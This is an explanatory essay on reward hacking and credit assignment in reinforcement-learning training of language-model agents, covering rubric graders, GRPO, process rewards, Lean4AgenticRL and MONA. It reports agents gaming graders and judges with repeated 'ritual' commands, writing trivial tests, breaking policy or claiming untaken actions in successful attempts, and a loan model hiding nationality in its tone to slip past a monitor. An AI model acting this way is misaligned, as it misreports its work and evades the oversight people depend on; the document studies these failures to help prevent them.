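When no program can check an answer, developers often have a model grade it against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for each task. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes small language models trained this way on medical and science questions. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that the grader judged an answer to have met. The models gave single replies rather than taking the long sequences of actions that agents take, but the experiment separates two errors that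 are usually hard to tell apart: the grader may misapply the rubric, or the rubric may leave out something important.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured the grader's errors by comparing its verdicts with those of three stronger models from different companies. When GPT-4o-mini, the weaker of their two graders, graded medical answers from the untrained model, it wrongly credited 10.3% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%, so it overstated the share of criteria met by only 3.5 percentage points. If these errors had been fixed noise, they would have done little harm.

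Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of criteria for which the policy had newly gained credit that all three stronger models rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose over the course of training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. The policy trained with the weak grader also got worse on HealthBench, a separate medical test, where its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

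The weak grader wrongly gave credit about seven times as many times as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of errors. They accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, inferred claims that the answer never made, or accepted a related topic in place of the required one. The proportion of each kind of error barely changed during training. The policy seems to have produced more and more of the kinds of answers that the grader had misjudged from the beginning, which is how f rises without any change to the checker.

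A stronger grader did not solve the second problem. After a model was trained on medical prompts with this grader, three judge models using the rubric preferred its answer to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. Completeness rose by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

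The likely cause is that about 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while under 9% checked for errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational. They ran each training configuration only once, and all their judges are language models that may share the same biases.

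### Whether any fixed checker can last

*The Verification Horizon* argues that a good reward needs to be practical at scale, faithful to what the user wants, and robust against an agent trying to score well. Most methods meet two of these requirements. Tests scale well and are fairly robust, but they check only a small part of what the user wants. Model judges also scale well and are more faithful, but a strong policy can exploit them. Expert review is faithful and robust, but far too slow. The Qwen team tried four kinds of reward, each relying more on open-ended judgement than tests do.

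For ordinary software repairs, the team used tests, together with the monitor and an AI judge that removed defective tasks from the training data. For web pages, it first tried judges that scored the source code and screenshots, but the policy learned to raise its score by writing increasingly long code. The team then built a judge that opens the page in a browser, clicks and types, and scores what happens. Training with this judge gave better results on test tasks and kept the code length stable.

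For everyday programming help, the team used the reactions of engineers at the company as the training signal. A model labelled each reply as approval, rejection or neither, and training made the approved stretches of work more likely and the rejected ones less likely. After the opening request, 3.5% of replies were approvals and 20.0% were rejections. The resulting model solved 59.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for a model trained to imitate all the recorded work. The team chose not to fit a reward model to the engineers' reactions because it expected a stronger policy to exploit one.

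The longest tasks were to write an entire software project from a description. An AI agent evaluated the result by inspecting it and writing its own tests. Early versions of this evaluator often read the code without running it. Some repaired the code before scoring it, which hid the defects, or excused failed tests. With better instructions, the evaluator picked the best of up to four projects in 67.4% of cases, up from 57.9%, but even more detailed instructions reduced this to 59.6%. The team used the evaluator to select training examples and did not test it as a reward for reinforcement learning. A model trained on 9,139 selected examples scored 23.5 on a test of such tasks, compared with 21.6 for one trained on the same number of random examples and 24.8 for one trained on all 19,050 examples.

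The Qwen team concludes from this work that no fixed reward function can remain effective as policies become more capable, so developers have to keep rebuilding their checkers. Its experience with software repairs supports this, because the policy still searched for published repairs after the team had closed the known leaks, and the team had to update the monitor's list of shortcuts throughout training. However, this evidence comes from one family of models and doesn't establish a universal law. A sound proof checker with a correct formal statement of the theorem never accepts a false proof, so f stays at 0 however capable the policy becomes. Most programming tasks have no such complete statement of what the user wants.

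The team also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide for every possible program whether it behaves in a given way. The theorem rules out a perfect universal checker, but it applies equally to weak and strong agents, so it doesn't explain why a checker that works today would fail later. A better explanation is that f depends on which wrong attempts a policy makes, and a more capable policy can find more wrong attempts that pass.

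## Assigning credit from one reward at the end

Even if the checker never made a mistake, training would still have the problem of credit assignment, which means working out which of the bug-fixing agent's three hundred steps led to the final reward. The most common methods for language models credit every step equally. This is correct on average over a very large number of attempts, but often wrong in the small samples that developers can practically collect.

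### The policy gradient

Training needs to know how a small change in the weights θ would change the average reward J(θ). That average is a sum over all possible trajectories, each weighted by its probability:

J(θ) = Σ P(τ) R(τ)

Changing the weights changes how likely each trajectory is, but not the reward it would earn. The slope of P equals P times the slope of log P, so

∇J(θ) = Σ P(τ) R(τ) ∇log P(τ) = E[ R(τ) ∇log P(τ) ]

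where ∇ means the slope with respect to every weight at once. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the probabilities of the agent's actions and of the environment's responses. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out because the weights don't affect them. Write aₜ for the action at step t, sₜ for everything the agent has seen by then, and H for the horizon:

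∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) × ( ∇log π(a₁|s₁) + ∇log π(a₂|s₂) + … + ∇log π(a_H|s_H) ) ]

This is the policy gradient. Each term in the inner brackets is the direction that makes one action more likely, and the same number, R(τ), multiplies all of them. Training estimates the average from a sample of attempts and moves the weights a little in the direction of that estimate. When an attempt succeeds, training therefore makes even its irrelevant or harmful actions more likely, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. In a language model every token counts as an action, so a single reward can multiply tens of thousands of terms.

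With rewards of 0 and 1, failed attempts would add nothing to the sum. Developers therefore usually subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, from each attempt's reward. The result, called the advantage, is how much better the attempt scored than expected. Training now makes the actions in failed attempts less likely, but the average gradient is unchanged. This is because action probabilities must add up to 1, which makes the baseline's contribution average to zero.

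Suppose the agent passes 40% of the time and deletes a configuration file in 30% of attempts, with no effect on the result. In 1,000 attempts, the deletion appears in 120 passes, each with an advantage of 0.6, and in 180 failures, each with an advantage of −0.4. These advantages sum to 72 − 72 = 0, so the deletion receives no net credit over many attempts, but with few attempts the positive and negative advantages rarely cancel.

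### Why longer tasks give noisier updates

*The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) traces the noise to two sources. The bracketed sum has one random term per token, so its variance grows with the length of the attempt. The whole sum is then multiplied by a single final reward, which depends partly on luck. If the terms are independent and similar in size, a 300-step attempt has 100 times the variance of a 3-step attempt, and training needs 100 times as many attempts to average it down to the same level.

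Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) prove in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that when the reward always lies between 0 and 1, the variance of the gradient estimate grows at most linearly with the horizon. Learning depends on the noise relative to the true gradient, which also grows at most linearly, provided the true gradient doesn't shrink as tasks get longer.

On many tasks, the training signal for each step weakens as the task gets longer. *h1* (2025) analyses a chain of steps that must all succeed before any reward arrives. On long chains, the signal-to-noise ratio for any one step is proportional to the number of attempts times the probability of completing the whole chain. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, every further 100 steps divides that probability by about 2.7, so training needs about 2.7 times as many attempts for an equally clear signal. *The Variance of Thought* (2026) reaches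 a similar result. Finding a good action takes a manageable number of samples, but estimating how good it is from final rewards takes a number that grows exponentially with the steps remaining.

Reinforcement learning has long used discounting to weaken the link between distant actions and rewards. An action taken k steps before the reward gets γᵏ times that reward, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99 and a reward at step 300, the steps in the earlier example of the deleted file would get these shares:

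| Step | What the agent does | Share of the final reward |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Deletes a file for no reason | 0.07 |
| 90 | Restores the file | 0.12 |
| 210 | Finds the real bug | 0.40 |
| 300 | Prints a closing summary | 1.00 |

The useless deletion now gets little credit, but only because it came early. The summary gets more than twice as much as the discovery. Discounting also lowers the value of slow successes. *AdaStep* (2026) describes two attempts at an online shopping task in which the agent made the same correct click on the same page. One attempt completed the purchase in 8 steps, while the other went through more pages and took 23. A method that discounts rewards and compares actions taken in the same situation gave the click an advantage of 3.33 in the short attempt and −1.51 in the long one.

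### What a step deserves

A fair measure of a step is how much it changes the chance of success. Suppose the bug-fixing agent starts with a 12.5% chance. Finding the bug at step 210 raises this to 90%, and a careless edit at step 280 reduces it to 0. By this measure, the discovery gets a credit of +0.775, the edit gets −0.9, and the steps that changed nothing get 0. These credits add up to −0.125, which is the final reward of 0 minus the starting chance. A method that uses only the final reward and the starting chance gives −0.125 to every step, so the discovery and the careless edit receive the same penalty. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) criticises the use of one baseline for a whole attempt because the chance of success changes as the agent works.

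Marvin Minsky described this problem in 1961, asking how a program that wins a game can divide the credit among the many decisions that led to the win. In his 1984 doctoral thesis, Richard Sutton developed a method in which the program learns to predict the outcome as it goes and credits each step with the change in the prediction. RUDDER, a 2018 method, trains a network to predict the final reward, uses the predictions to estimate which earlier decisions led to it, and reassigns the reward to those decisions.

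A critic is a network that predicts future reward from the current situation. PPO, the reinforcement-learning method behind early preference training, uses one. For a language model, the critic is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computing power. It is also hard to make the critic accurate at every token when only the last token has a score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) gave these reasons for introducing group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no critic.

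### GRPO on eight attempts with one pass

GRPO replaces the critic's prediction with a comparison between several attempts at the same task:

1. The current policy makes a group of attempts at one task.
2. The checker, or a reward model, scores each attempt.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This is the attempt's advantage.
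4. Every token in the attempt receives that advantage.
5. The weights move so that tokens with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. A limit on how far each token's probability can usefully move keeps the update small.

Suppose the bug-fixing agent makes eight attempts and one passes. The average reward is 1/8, or 0.125. The standard deviation is the square root of (0.875² + 7 × 0.125²)/8, or 0.331.

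| Attempt | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one that passed | 1 | 0.875 | +2.65 |
| Each of the seven that failed | 0 | −0.125 | −0.38 |

If the passing attempt contains 50,000 tokens, each gets an advantage of +2.65, including the tokens in the command that deleted the file. (The original formula then averages over the attempt's tokens, so each token in a longer attempt has less influence.) Suppose two of the failed attempts also deleted the file at the same point. The advantages for the deletion then add up to 2.65 − 2 × 0.38 = 1.89, so this update makes the deletion more likely. Another group of attempts might make it less likely by a similar amount.

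Dividing by the standard deviation gives unusual results more weight. With four passes out of eight, the advantages would be only +1 and −1. Some developers skip the division, in which case a single pass out of eight gets +0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. Both versions give every step within an attempt the same advantage.

Wei and colleagues measured the drawbacks of this simplicity in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They compared GRPO with PPO, whose critic reduces the noise but can point the update in the wrong direction if its predictions are poor. One set of runs used a simulated pendulum with a reward only at the end of each attempt. When the task lasted 5 steps, a GRPO variant without the division needed 4 attempts per update to outperform a version of PPO that relied heavily on its critic. It needed 256 attempts at 25 steps and 65,536 at 200 steps.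 In the experiment with language-model agents, which worked at a command line for up to 64 turns, GRPO matched PPO only at the largest batch, 2,048 attempts. That experiment had one training run per setting, so the evidence for the effect of task length comes mainly from the simpler tasks.

### How little one result tells

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail or all pass, because every reward equals the group's average and every advantage is 0. Liu and colleagues give the probability of such a group as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the success rate and G is the number of attempts in the group. At a success rate of 1%, about 92% of groups of eight contain no pass (0.99⁸).

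The information in a single pass-or-fail result also depends on p. In bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds, it averages

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Success rate | Groups of eight that give an update | Information per attempt | Attempts for an even chance of at least one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.2% | 1 bit | 1 |
| 10% | 57.0% | 0.47 bits | 7 |
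| 1% | 7.7% | 0.08 bits | 69 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.01 bits | 693 |

Larger groups help, but on hard tasks their size has to grow roughly in proportion to 1/p, where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and each attempt may take hundreds of steps. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two models trained on real software repairs with groups of eight attempts. On average, only 25.9 of the 64 groups in each batch were usable for the smaller model and 30.9 for the larger one, so more than half provided no learning signal.

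*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares training on a single final reward with ordinary language-model training, in which a model predicts the next token of existing text. It roughly estimates that each token still provides about 3 bits of information late in ordinary training. An agent that writes a million tokens before a pass-or-fail check receives at most 1 bit for all of them. These figures are upper limits, so a model may learn less, and some bits are more useful than others. Knowing whether a repair worked is usually more useful than knowing the exact wording of a forum comment. Scoring partial success could also provide more than one bit.

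Success rates tend to be low on long tasks because small errors compound. If a task needs 100 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the agent completes it 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of the time. With 500 steps, the figure is 0.7%, though raising per-step reliability to 99.9% would bring it up to 61%. This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent and that the agent can never undo one. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a study of long tasks, notes that its accuracy measure leaves out self-correction, which could help wherever mistakes are easy to reverse. For example, an agent that deletes a file and then restores it loses some time but can still complete the task. Rewards are therefore sparsest on tasks at the edge of what an agent can do, which is also where developers most want it to learn.

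### Measured failures in language-model agents

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, examined the training signal in GRPO. They trained a small open model on ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household chores such as heating an object and putting it away. The model made eight attempts at each task, each with up to 30 steps and a reward of 0 or 1 at the end. Throughout training, between 39% and 47% of attempts reached at least one subgoal but failed the task, earning the same 0 as attempts that reached none. At the start, nearly every attempt had an advantage close to 0, and after 150 rounds of training about 55% still did.

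*ProCredit* (2026) trained two larger models and found that some attempts got measurably further than others in 54.9% of one model's groups with no pass and 38.6% of the other's. An outcome-only reward would have discarded these differences in progress.

Wang and colleagues also examined actions that the agent repeated in the same situation across attempts. At the peak, over 40% of these actions had a positive advantage in one attempt and a negative one in another. When added together, the opposing training signals mostly cancelled, leaving less than 20% of their total size. Conflicting signs can occur even when the method is working correctly, because an action that leads to success half the time should appear in both successful and failed attempts. What remains after cancellation can be the correct signal. But training uses compute on every attempt and learns from this small remainder,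 which random variation can easily outweigh.

The resulting agent did worse on longer tasks. It completed 76.7% of tasks that need at most four steps and 53.5% of those that need more than seven. When Wang and colleagues also gave credit for reaching subgoals, one of the step-level methods covered in the next section, the same model completed 92.9% of the long tasks. This is good evidence that credit assignment was limiting the agent, since the model could learn the tasks. The comparison between short and long tasks is weaker evidence because the scores on long tasks are identical to those on one type of chore, which involves two objects. The difficulty may therefore come partly from the type of task rather than its length. All the runs used a single random seed.

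Training can reinforce a wrong action if the attempt succeeds anyway. In one ALFWorld task from *AdaStep*, the agent needed to cool a pot. In four attempts it washed the pot in the sink, which doesn't cool it, but one of those attempts succeeded because of what the agent did later. The method that compares actions in the same situation gave the washing an advantage of 4.13 in that attempt and −0.74 in each of the other three. These add up to 1.91, so the agent became more likely to wash pots it had been told to cool. This method accounts for where an action took place more precisely than GRPO does, but the advantage it assigned still depended on what happened afterwards.

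Conversely, useful steps in failed attempts are penalized. *TAPO* (2026), a paper on agents that search for information, points out that if the final answer is wrong, a search that finds the right evidence receives the same penalty as a pointless one. It calls this a bias in GRPO because the penalty ignores the cases in which the same search would have led to success. Over many attempts, those successes occur and supply the missing credit, but on a task the agent almost never completes, they may not occur during training at all.

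Wasted steps can even receive less blame than others. *My FAULT* (2026) examined failed 30-step attempts and found that, under a GRPO baseline, steps with no effect received only 0.48 times the blame they would have received if it were split equally across steps. In every attempt that contained an invalid command, the largest penalty went to an invalid command. The analysis covered single training runs, but it suggests that an agent could learn to avoid invalid commands while still taking useless steps.

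*Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) gives an example of such an agent after training, on the task of heating a cup and putting it away. The GRPO-trained agent found a cup late and then carried it around without heating it until the 50-step limit. An agent trained with a separate credit for each step finished in nine steps. This is a selected example, but the behaviour makes sense, because when almost every attempt uses up all its steps and fails, the reward doesn't favour purposeful wandering over aimless wandering.

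Learning can also collapse after a good start. Li and colleagues observed models that improved for hundreds of updates until the size of the gradient surged and their scores dropped sharply. They attribute the surges to high variance in the gradient. Using a baseline that changes from token to token kept training stable, and groups of four then matched the results of groups of 32.

### Rule-breaking successes and honest failures

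An agent can break rules and still reach the right result, and a single final reward then reinforces the violations along with the useful work. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) measured how often successful attempts break rules. They tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, using a benchmark that judges mainly the final result. GPT-5 then checked every conversation, including its own, for violations such as forbidden actions, misstated policies, invented data and claims of actions the agent never took. Depending on the model and the setting, 27% to 78% of the successes contained at least one violation. In the shop, Mistral-Large-3's success rate fell from 68% to 16% when violations counted as failures.

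Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline cases themselves and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them for each model. The violations range from an unanswered question to an action that the airline's policy prohibited, but all count equally. They evaluated finished models and did no training. But if developers used the benchmark's score as a reward, each of these attempts would earn a 1, and in a group that also contained failures, a forbidden action would receive the same positive advantage as the rest of the attempt.

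Part of this is misspecification, because a reward that ignores a rule doesn't measure everything the designers want. Credit assignment is a separate problem that would remain even with a perfect reward. Suppose a checker scored every attempt as a fully informed designer would: 1 for a clean repair, 0.7 for a real repair in which the agent changed a file it had been told to leave alone, and 0 for a failure. In a group with one such 0.7 and seven failures, the average is 0.0875. The 0.7 attempt is well above that average, so this update makes the forbidden change more likely, even though the score includes the right deduction for it.

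More attempts help in this case. Once the agent can repair the bug reliably, a group might contain four clean repairs and four with the forbidden change. The average reward is then 0.85, with the clean repairs 0.15 above it and the others 0.15 below, so training starts to discourage the violation. With a reward based only on the tests, all eight attempts would earn 1 and the group would give no update. In *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that when every answer in a group is correct, an outcome-only reward cannot improve the steps behind them.

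If breaking the rule helps the agent pass, more training makes the violation more common. Suppose the agent skips a required backup in half of 1,000 attempts, which saves steps and raises its pass rate from 40% to 50%. The average reward is 0.45. Attempts without the backup receive a total credit of 250 × 0.55 − 250 × 0.45 = +25, and attempts with it receive 200 × 0.55 − 300 × 0.45 = −25. The test results are correct, and so is the credit, because skipping the backup does cause more passes. With perfect credit assignment, the agent would only learn to skip it sooner. A violation that doesn't affect the pass rate gets an average credit of 0, like the useless deletion, so training neither removes nor favours it.

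Similarly, an agent that admits "I could not fix this; one test still fails" gets a reward of 0, as does one that breaks the code and claims to have fixed it. If the agent writes its report after finishing all the work, the report can't change the test result, so on average the reward favours neither honest nor false wording. The reward therefore does nothing to preserve any honesty the model had before training.

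The reward does discourage an honest report when the agent would have to give it instead of trying again. Suppose the agent has run out of good ideas. If it stops and explains what it found, its chance of passing is 0. If it makes a wild guess, the chance might be 5%, and a failed guess gets the same reward as the report, even if it leaves the project in a worse state. Training with a reward of 0 or 1 would therefore favour guessing even if the tests never passed a wrong repair.

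## Rewards for intermediate steps and shorter optimisation horizons

A developer could reward the bug-fixing agent for reproducing the bug and finding the faulty function, as well as for passing the tests. Process rewards like these arrive soon after the steps that earned them, and they distinguish between attempts that would get the same score on the final tests. But each one is also a new proxy, and the agent may find a way to earn it without making progress.

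Liu and colleagues trained Explorer-Zero with a reward of 1 for a completed task and, for a failed attempt, the fraction of its subtasks that the agent completed. When all eight attempts at a task fail, a pass-or-fail reward gives no update. With subtask rewards, there is no update only if all eight complete the same number of subtasks. If half of failed attempts complete no subtasks, 30% complete one and 20% complete two, the chance that all eight match is 0.5⁸ + 0.3⁸ + 0.2⁸, or about 0.4%.

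However, a subtask counts towards the reward even if the agent later undoes it. An attempt that completes every subtask and then spoils the result earns a reward of 1, the same as a success. Training would favour such attempts wherever they are easier than finishing the task.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Reward shaping, or adding rewards to guide learning, went wrong in an early experiment. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward whenever it headed towards the goal.

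Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this problem. The developer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. A step from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Adding this bonus never changes which policy is best.

A loop of three states shows why the form of the intermediate reward matters. This example adapts one from Klassen's (2016) lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The bug-fixing agent is in state A when it has only the bug report, in B when it has reproduced the bug, and in C when it has written a working repair. From C it can submit the repair and earn 1, or undo everything and return to A. Each step costs 0.01. One developer adds a plain bonus of 0.2 for each step forward. Another uses potentials of 0 for A, 0.2 for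 B, 0.4 for C and 0 for the end of the attempt, with γ = 1.

| Move | Original reward | With plain bonus | With potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B: reproduce the bug | −0.01 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| B to C: write the repair | −0.01 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| C to A: undo everything | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.41 |
| C to end: submit | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| **One full lap, A to A** | −0.03 | 0.37 | −0.03 |
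| **Straight to submission** | 0.97 | 1.37 | 0.97 |

With the plain bonus, the agent gains 0.37 on every lap of undoing and redoing the repair, so the best policy is to keep doing this until the step limit. The potential-based bonus subtracts 0.4 when the agent undoes its work, so the agent loses 0.03 per lap, as it did originally.

The same cancellation happens on any path. Over a whole attempt, the discounted bonuses are

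(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

because each potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and the last one is 0. All attempts at a task start in the same state, so they all receive the same total bonus. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from rescaling the reward, any other kind of change can make a worse policy come out best, unless the developer knows more about the environment.

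The guarantee applies to R, not to the intended objective U, so if special-casing the tests earned the full reward before shaping, it still does afterwards. The bonus also adds no information about what the designers want. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, the bonus has the same effect as using the potential to initialise the learner's value estimates.

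The bonuses add up to the same total for every attempt, so they also have no effect on a method such as GRPO if it only compares totals. They help methods that credit each step with the rewards that follow it. If Φ is the agent's current chance of success and γ is 1, the bonus for a step is the change in that chance, which is the fair measure of credit from the previous section. Klassen notes that setting Φ to the best achievable future reward would make learning easy, but a developer who knew that value for every state would have little need to train the agent.

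### Process and outcome supervision in mathematics

Nobody has a reliable potential function for a half-repaired software project. Language-model researchers instead tried judging individual steps, starting with mathematics, where people can check a solution line by line. Outcome supervision uses only the correctness of the final answer, while process supervision uses the correctness of each step.

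Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of feedback on school-level problems. A model that learned from final answers got 23.5% of problems wrong, and one that learned to imitate human solutions step by step got 22.3% wrong. But when the final answer was right, annotators found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of the first model's solutions and 11.4% of the second's. The last two figures are rough, because annotators often disagreed about what counted as an error.

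Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used a stronger model, harder problems and far more feedback, with 800,000 human labels on individual steps. They trained one scoring model on these labels and another on final answers, then used each to choose the best of many candidate solutions. The model trained on steps chose correct solutions for 78.2% of a 500-problem test set, clearly outperforming the one trained on final answers. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 candidates per question, the model trained on steps scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the one trained on final answers and 61.3% for choosing the most common answer.

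The two large scorers were trained on different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with small models trained on identical solutions, and process supervision again produced the more accurate scorer. But they never trained the model that wrote the solutions against either kind of scorer. Their results show that step labels make a scorer more accurate on ordinary solutions, but not whether it would stay accurate against a policy that is learning to produce steps it scores highly.

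### Checking an agent's intermediate work

For agents that use tools, programs can check some intermediate results without human labels. Xu and colleagues' plug-and play verifiers checked, for example, whether a quotation appeared in its source and whether an arithmetic equation was correct. A small model trained with these checks answered 60.18% of questions correctly on HotpotQA, a test that requires combining several pieces of evidence, compared with 57.73% for ordinary GRPO. Subgoal rewards brought a much larger gain on long tasks in the household text game, where people had written the rules that defined progress.

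Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a passed check establishes only the property it tests. A quotation can match its source perfectly and have nothing to do with the question. The weighting therefore matters. After 50 updates on final answers alone, the total reward for an attempt was

w × (answer score) + (1 − w) × (process score)

with both scores between 0 and 1, and w drawn at random from the same range for each group of attempts. Whenever w is below 0.5, a wrong answer that passes every check earns more than a right answer that passes none. The process score can't exceed 1, however, so an agent can't increase it indefinitely by producing more things to check.

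### Lean4AgenticRL and ritual testing

Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, designed a reward for coding and command-line agents that operates at three levels. The agent first explores the task and writes a plan with stages, such as reproducing the issue, fixing it and verifying the fix. A larger language model translates the plan into Lean, a language for writing programs and machine-checked proofs, and states what must be true at the end of each stage. After the attempt, a model assigns every step to a stage. The levels are:

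- **Outcome (α):** 1 if the attempt passes the final tests, −1 if it fails.
- **Stage (β):** 1 if the stage achieved its stated goal, −1 if it did not. Code decides this where it can, and a language model judges the rest.
- **Tool call (γ):** −1 if the step breaks one of six rules, 0 otherwise. (This γ is unrelated to the discount factor.)

The stage reward has a weight of 0.5 in a passing attempt and 0.2 in a failing one. A step that breaks a rule receives −1 or less, whatever else happened:

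| | Stage goal met | Stage goal missed | Step breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt passes | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Attempt fails | −0.8 | −1.2 | −1 or −1.2 |

A step that breaks no rules always earns more in a passing attempt than any step in a failing one, so doing well in one stage can't make up for failing the tests. Wang and colleagues use the stage and tool-call rewards only in groups of attempts where none pass or at least 75% do, since the outcome reward gives a less stable signal there. Training then compares each step only with steps from the same stage in other attempts, so it doesn't compare testing with reading files.

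When every attempt in a group fails, only the stage and tool-call rewards determine what the agent learns, and a language model judge decides part of the stage reward. Wang and colleagues anticipated that the agent would exploit this judge with rituals. If a stage requires repeated fixing and retesting, the agent can run the same test command several times without changing anything, and the judge may accept this as persistence.

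The six rules target such rituals. They penalise the same command run three times in a row, commands that do nothing, shell commands that only print fixed text, scripts that do the same, steps before the last that take no action, and commands repeated within a stage when nothing has changed. Wang and colleagues did not reward the agent for obeying the rules, because it could have collected that reward by adding harmless steps.

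They tested the rules by removing them from a 30-step training run on software repairs. The resulting model solved 49.4% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.0% with the rules and 44.0% before training. It also repeated commands 66.8% more often than the untrained model, and its transcripts filled with fixed messages and placeholder commands. With the rules, these behaviours almost disappeared.

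This is direct evidence that an agent can learn to game a process reward, and that a simple penalty can stop the specific rituals it covers. It is weaker evidence that the agent stopped gaming the judge, because the same rules were used to train the agent and to count the rituals. The rules are also a proxy and can penalise good work, such as rerunning an unchanged test that fails only intermittently.

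The stage rewards provided information that the outcome reward lacked. On one difficult task, the larger of the two models that Wang and colleagues trained failed before training and at two later checkpoints, so α stayed at −1, but the share of stages that met their goals rose from 2 of 8 to 4 of 7 and then 5 of 6 before the model solved the task. The smaller model's score on software repairs rose for 15 training steps under outcome-only GRPO, then fell back near its starting level by step 20. It improved steadily under the three-level reward. That comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward's structure, because the three-level method also used judgements from other, often larger models.

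### Estimating a step's value from outcomes

Individual steps can be given credit without a judge. Uesato and colleagues also trained a scoring model using only final results. They generated 96 solutions to each problem and labelled every step in a solution "correct" if the solution ended in the right answer. From these labels, the model learned to predict after each step how likely the solution was to succeed. As in Sutton's method, the change in the prediction after each step estimates that step's credit.

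The scorer's predictions agreed more closely with human judgements of the steps than with the outcome labels it had learned from. Uesato and colleagues then had the scorer pick the best of 96 complete solutions and trained the policy to imitate it. Of the solutions with right answers, 5.5% contained wrong reasoning, compared with 12.4% when they selected training examples by final answer alone. They caution that the effect may be specific to these problems. There is good reason to expect this, because a wrong step in school arithmetic rarely leads to the right answer.

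This approach and Lean4AgenticRL fail in different ways. Running the same test five times doesn't change the chance of passing, so an accurate outcome-based estimate gives the repetition no credit. But writing code that special-cases the tests greatly raises that chance, so the same estimate gives it a lot of credit. The estimate measures only how much each step contributed to the reward, not whether the agent fixed the bug. A judge of stages could detect that the bug was never fixed, although the agent might learn to fool the judge.

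### MONA: one step at a time, with an overseer's foresight

Some exploits need several steps that look harmless individually. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed removing the incentive for such exploits by changing how far ahead training optimises. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest value of

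reward now + expected rewards from all later steps

whereas MONA favours the action with the highest value of

reward now + overseer's approval

The overseer, who may be a person or another model, judges how useful the action seems for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

Suppose an agent writes tests in one step and code in the next, and earns a reward for passing its own tests. The overseer gives thorough tests 0.7 and correct but trivial ones 0.6. The agent's code would earn 0.5 on the thorough tests and 0.95 on the trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the rewards from both steps, so it favours trivial tests (0.6 + 0.95 = 1.55) over thorough ones (0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2). MONA updates the test-writing step using only the overseer's score for that step, so it favours thorough tests even if the overseer doesn't recognise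 the exploit.

Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with a Gemini 1.5 Flash model. A language model scored whether the tests were valid and correct but ignored how much they covered. Ordinary training led to trivial tests and code that scored well on them but badly on hidden, high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on the hidden tests. Both methods used the same rewards, including the score for the first step, so adding a process reward was not enough to prevent the exploit. The exploit depended on whether the later reward also influenced the earlier step.

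In Farquhar and colleagues' second environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the rewritten text. They constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to encode the nationality in its tone. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality almost never flagged the text. With MONA, changing the nationality had no effect on the decision, and the model scored about as well as it could without that information.

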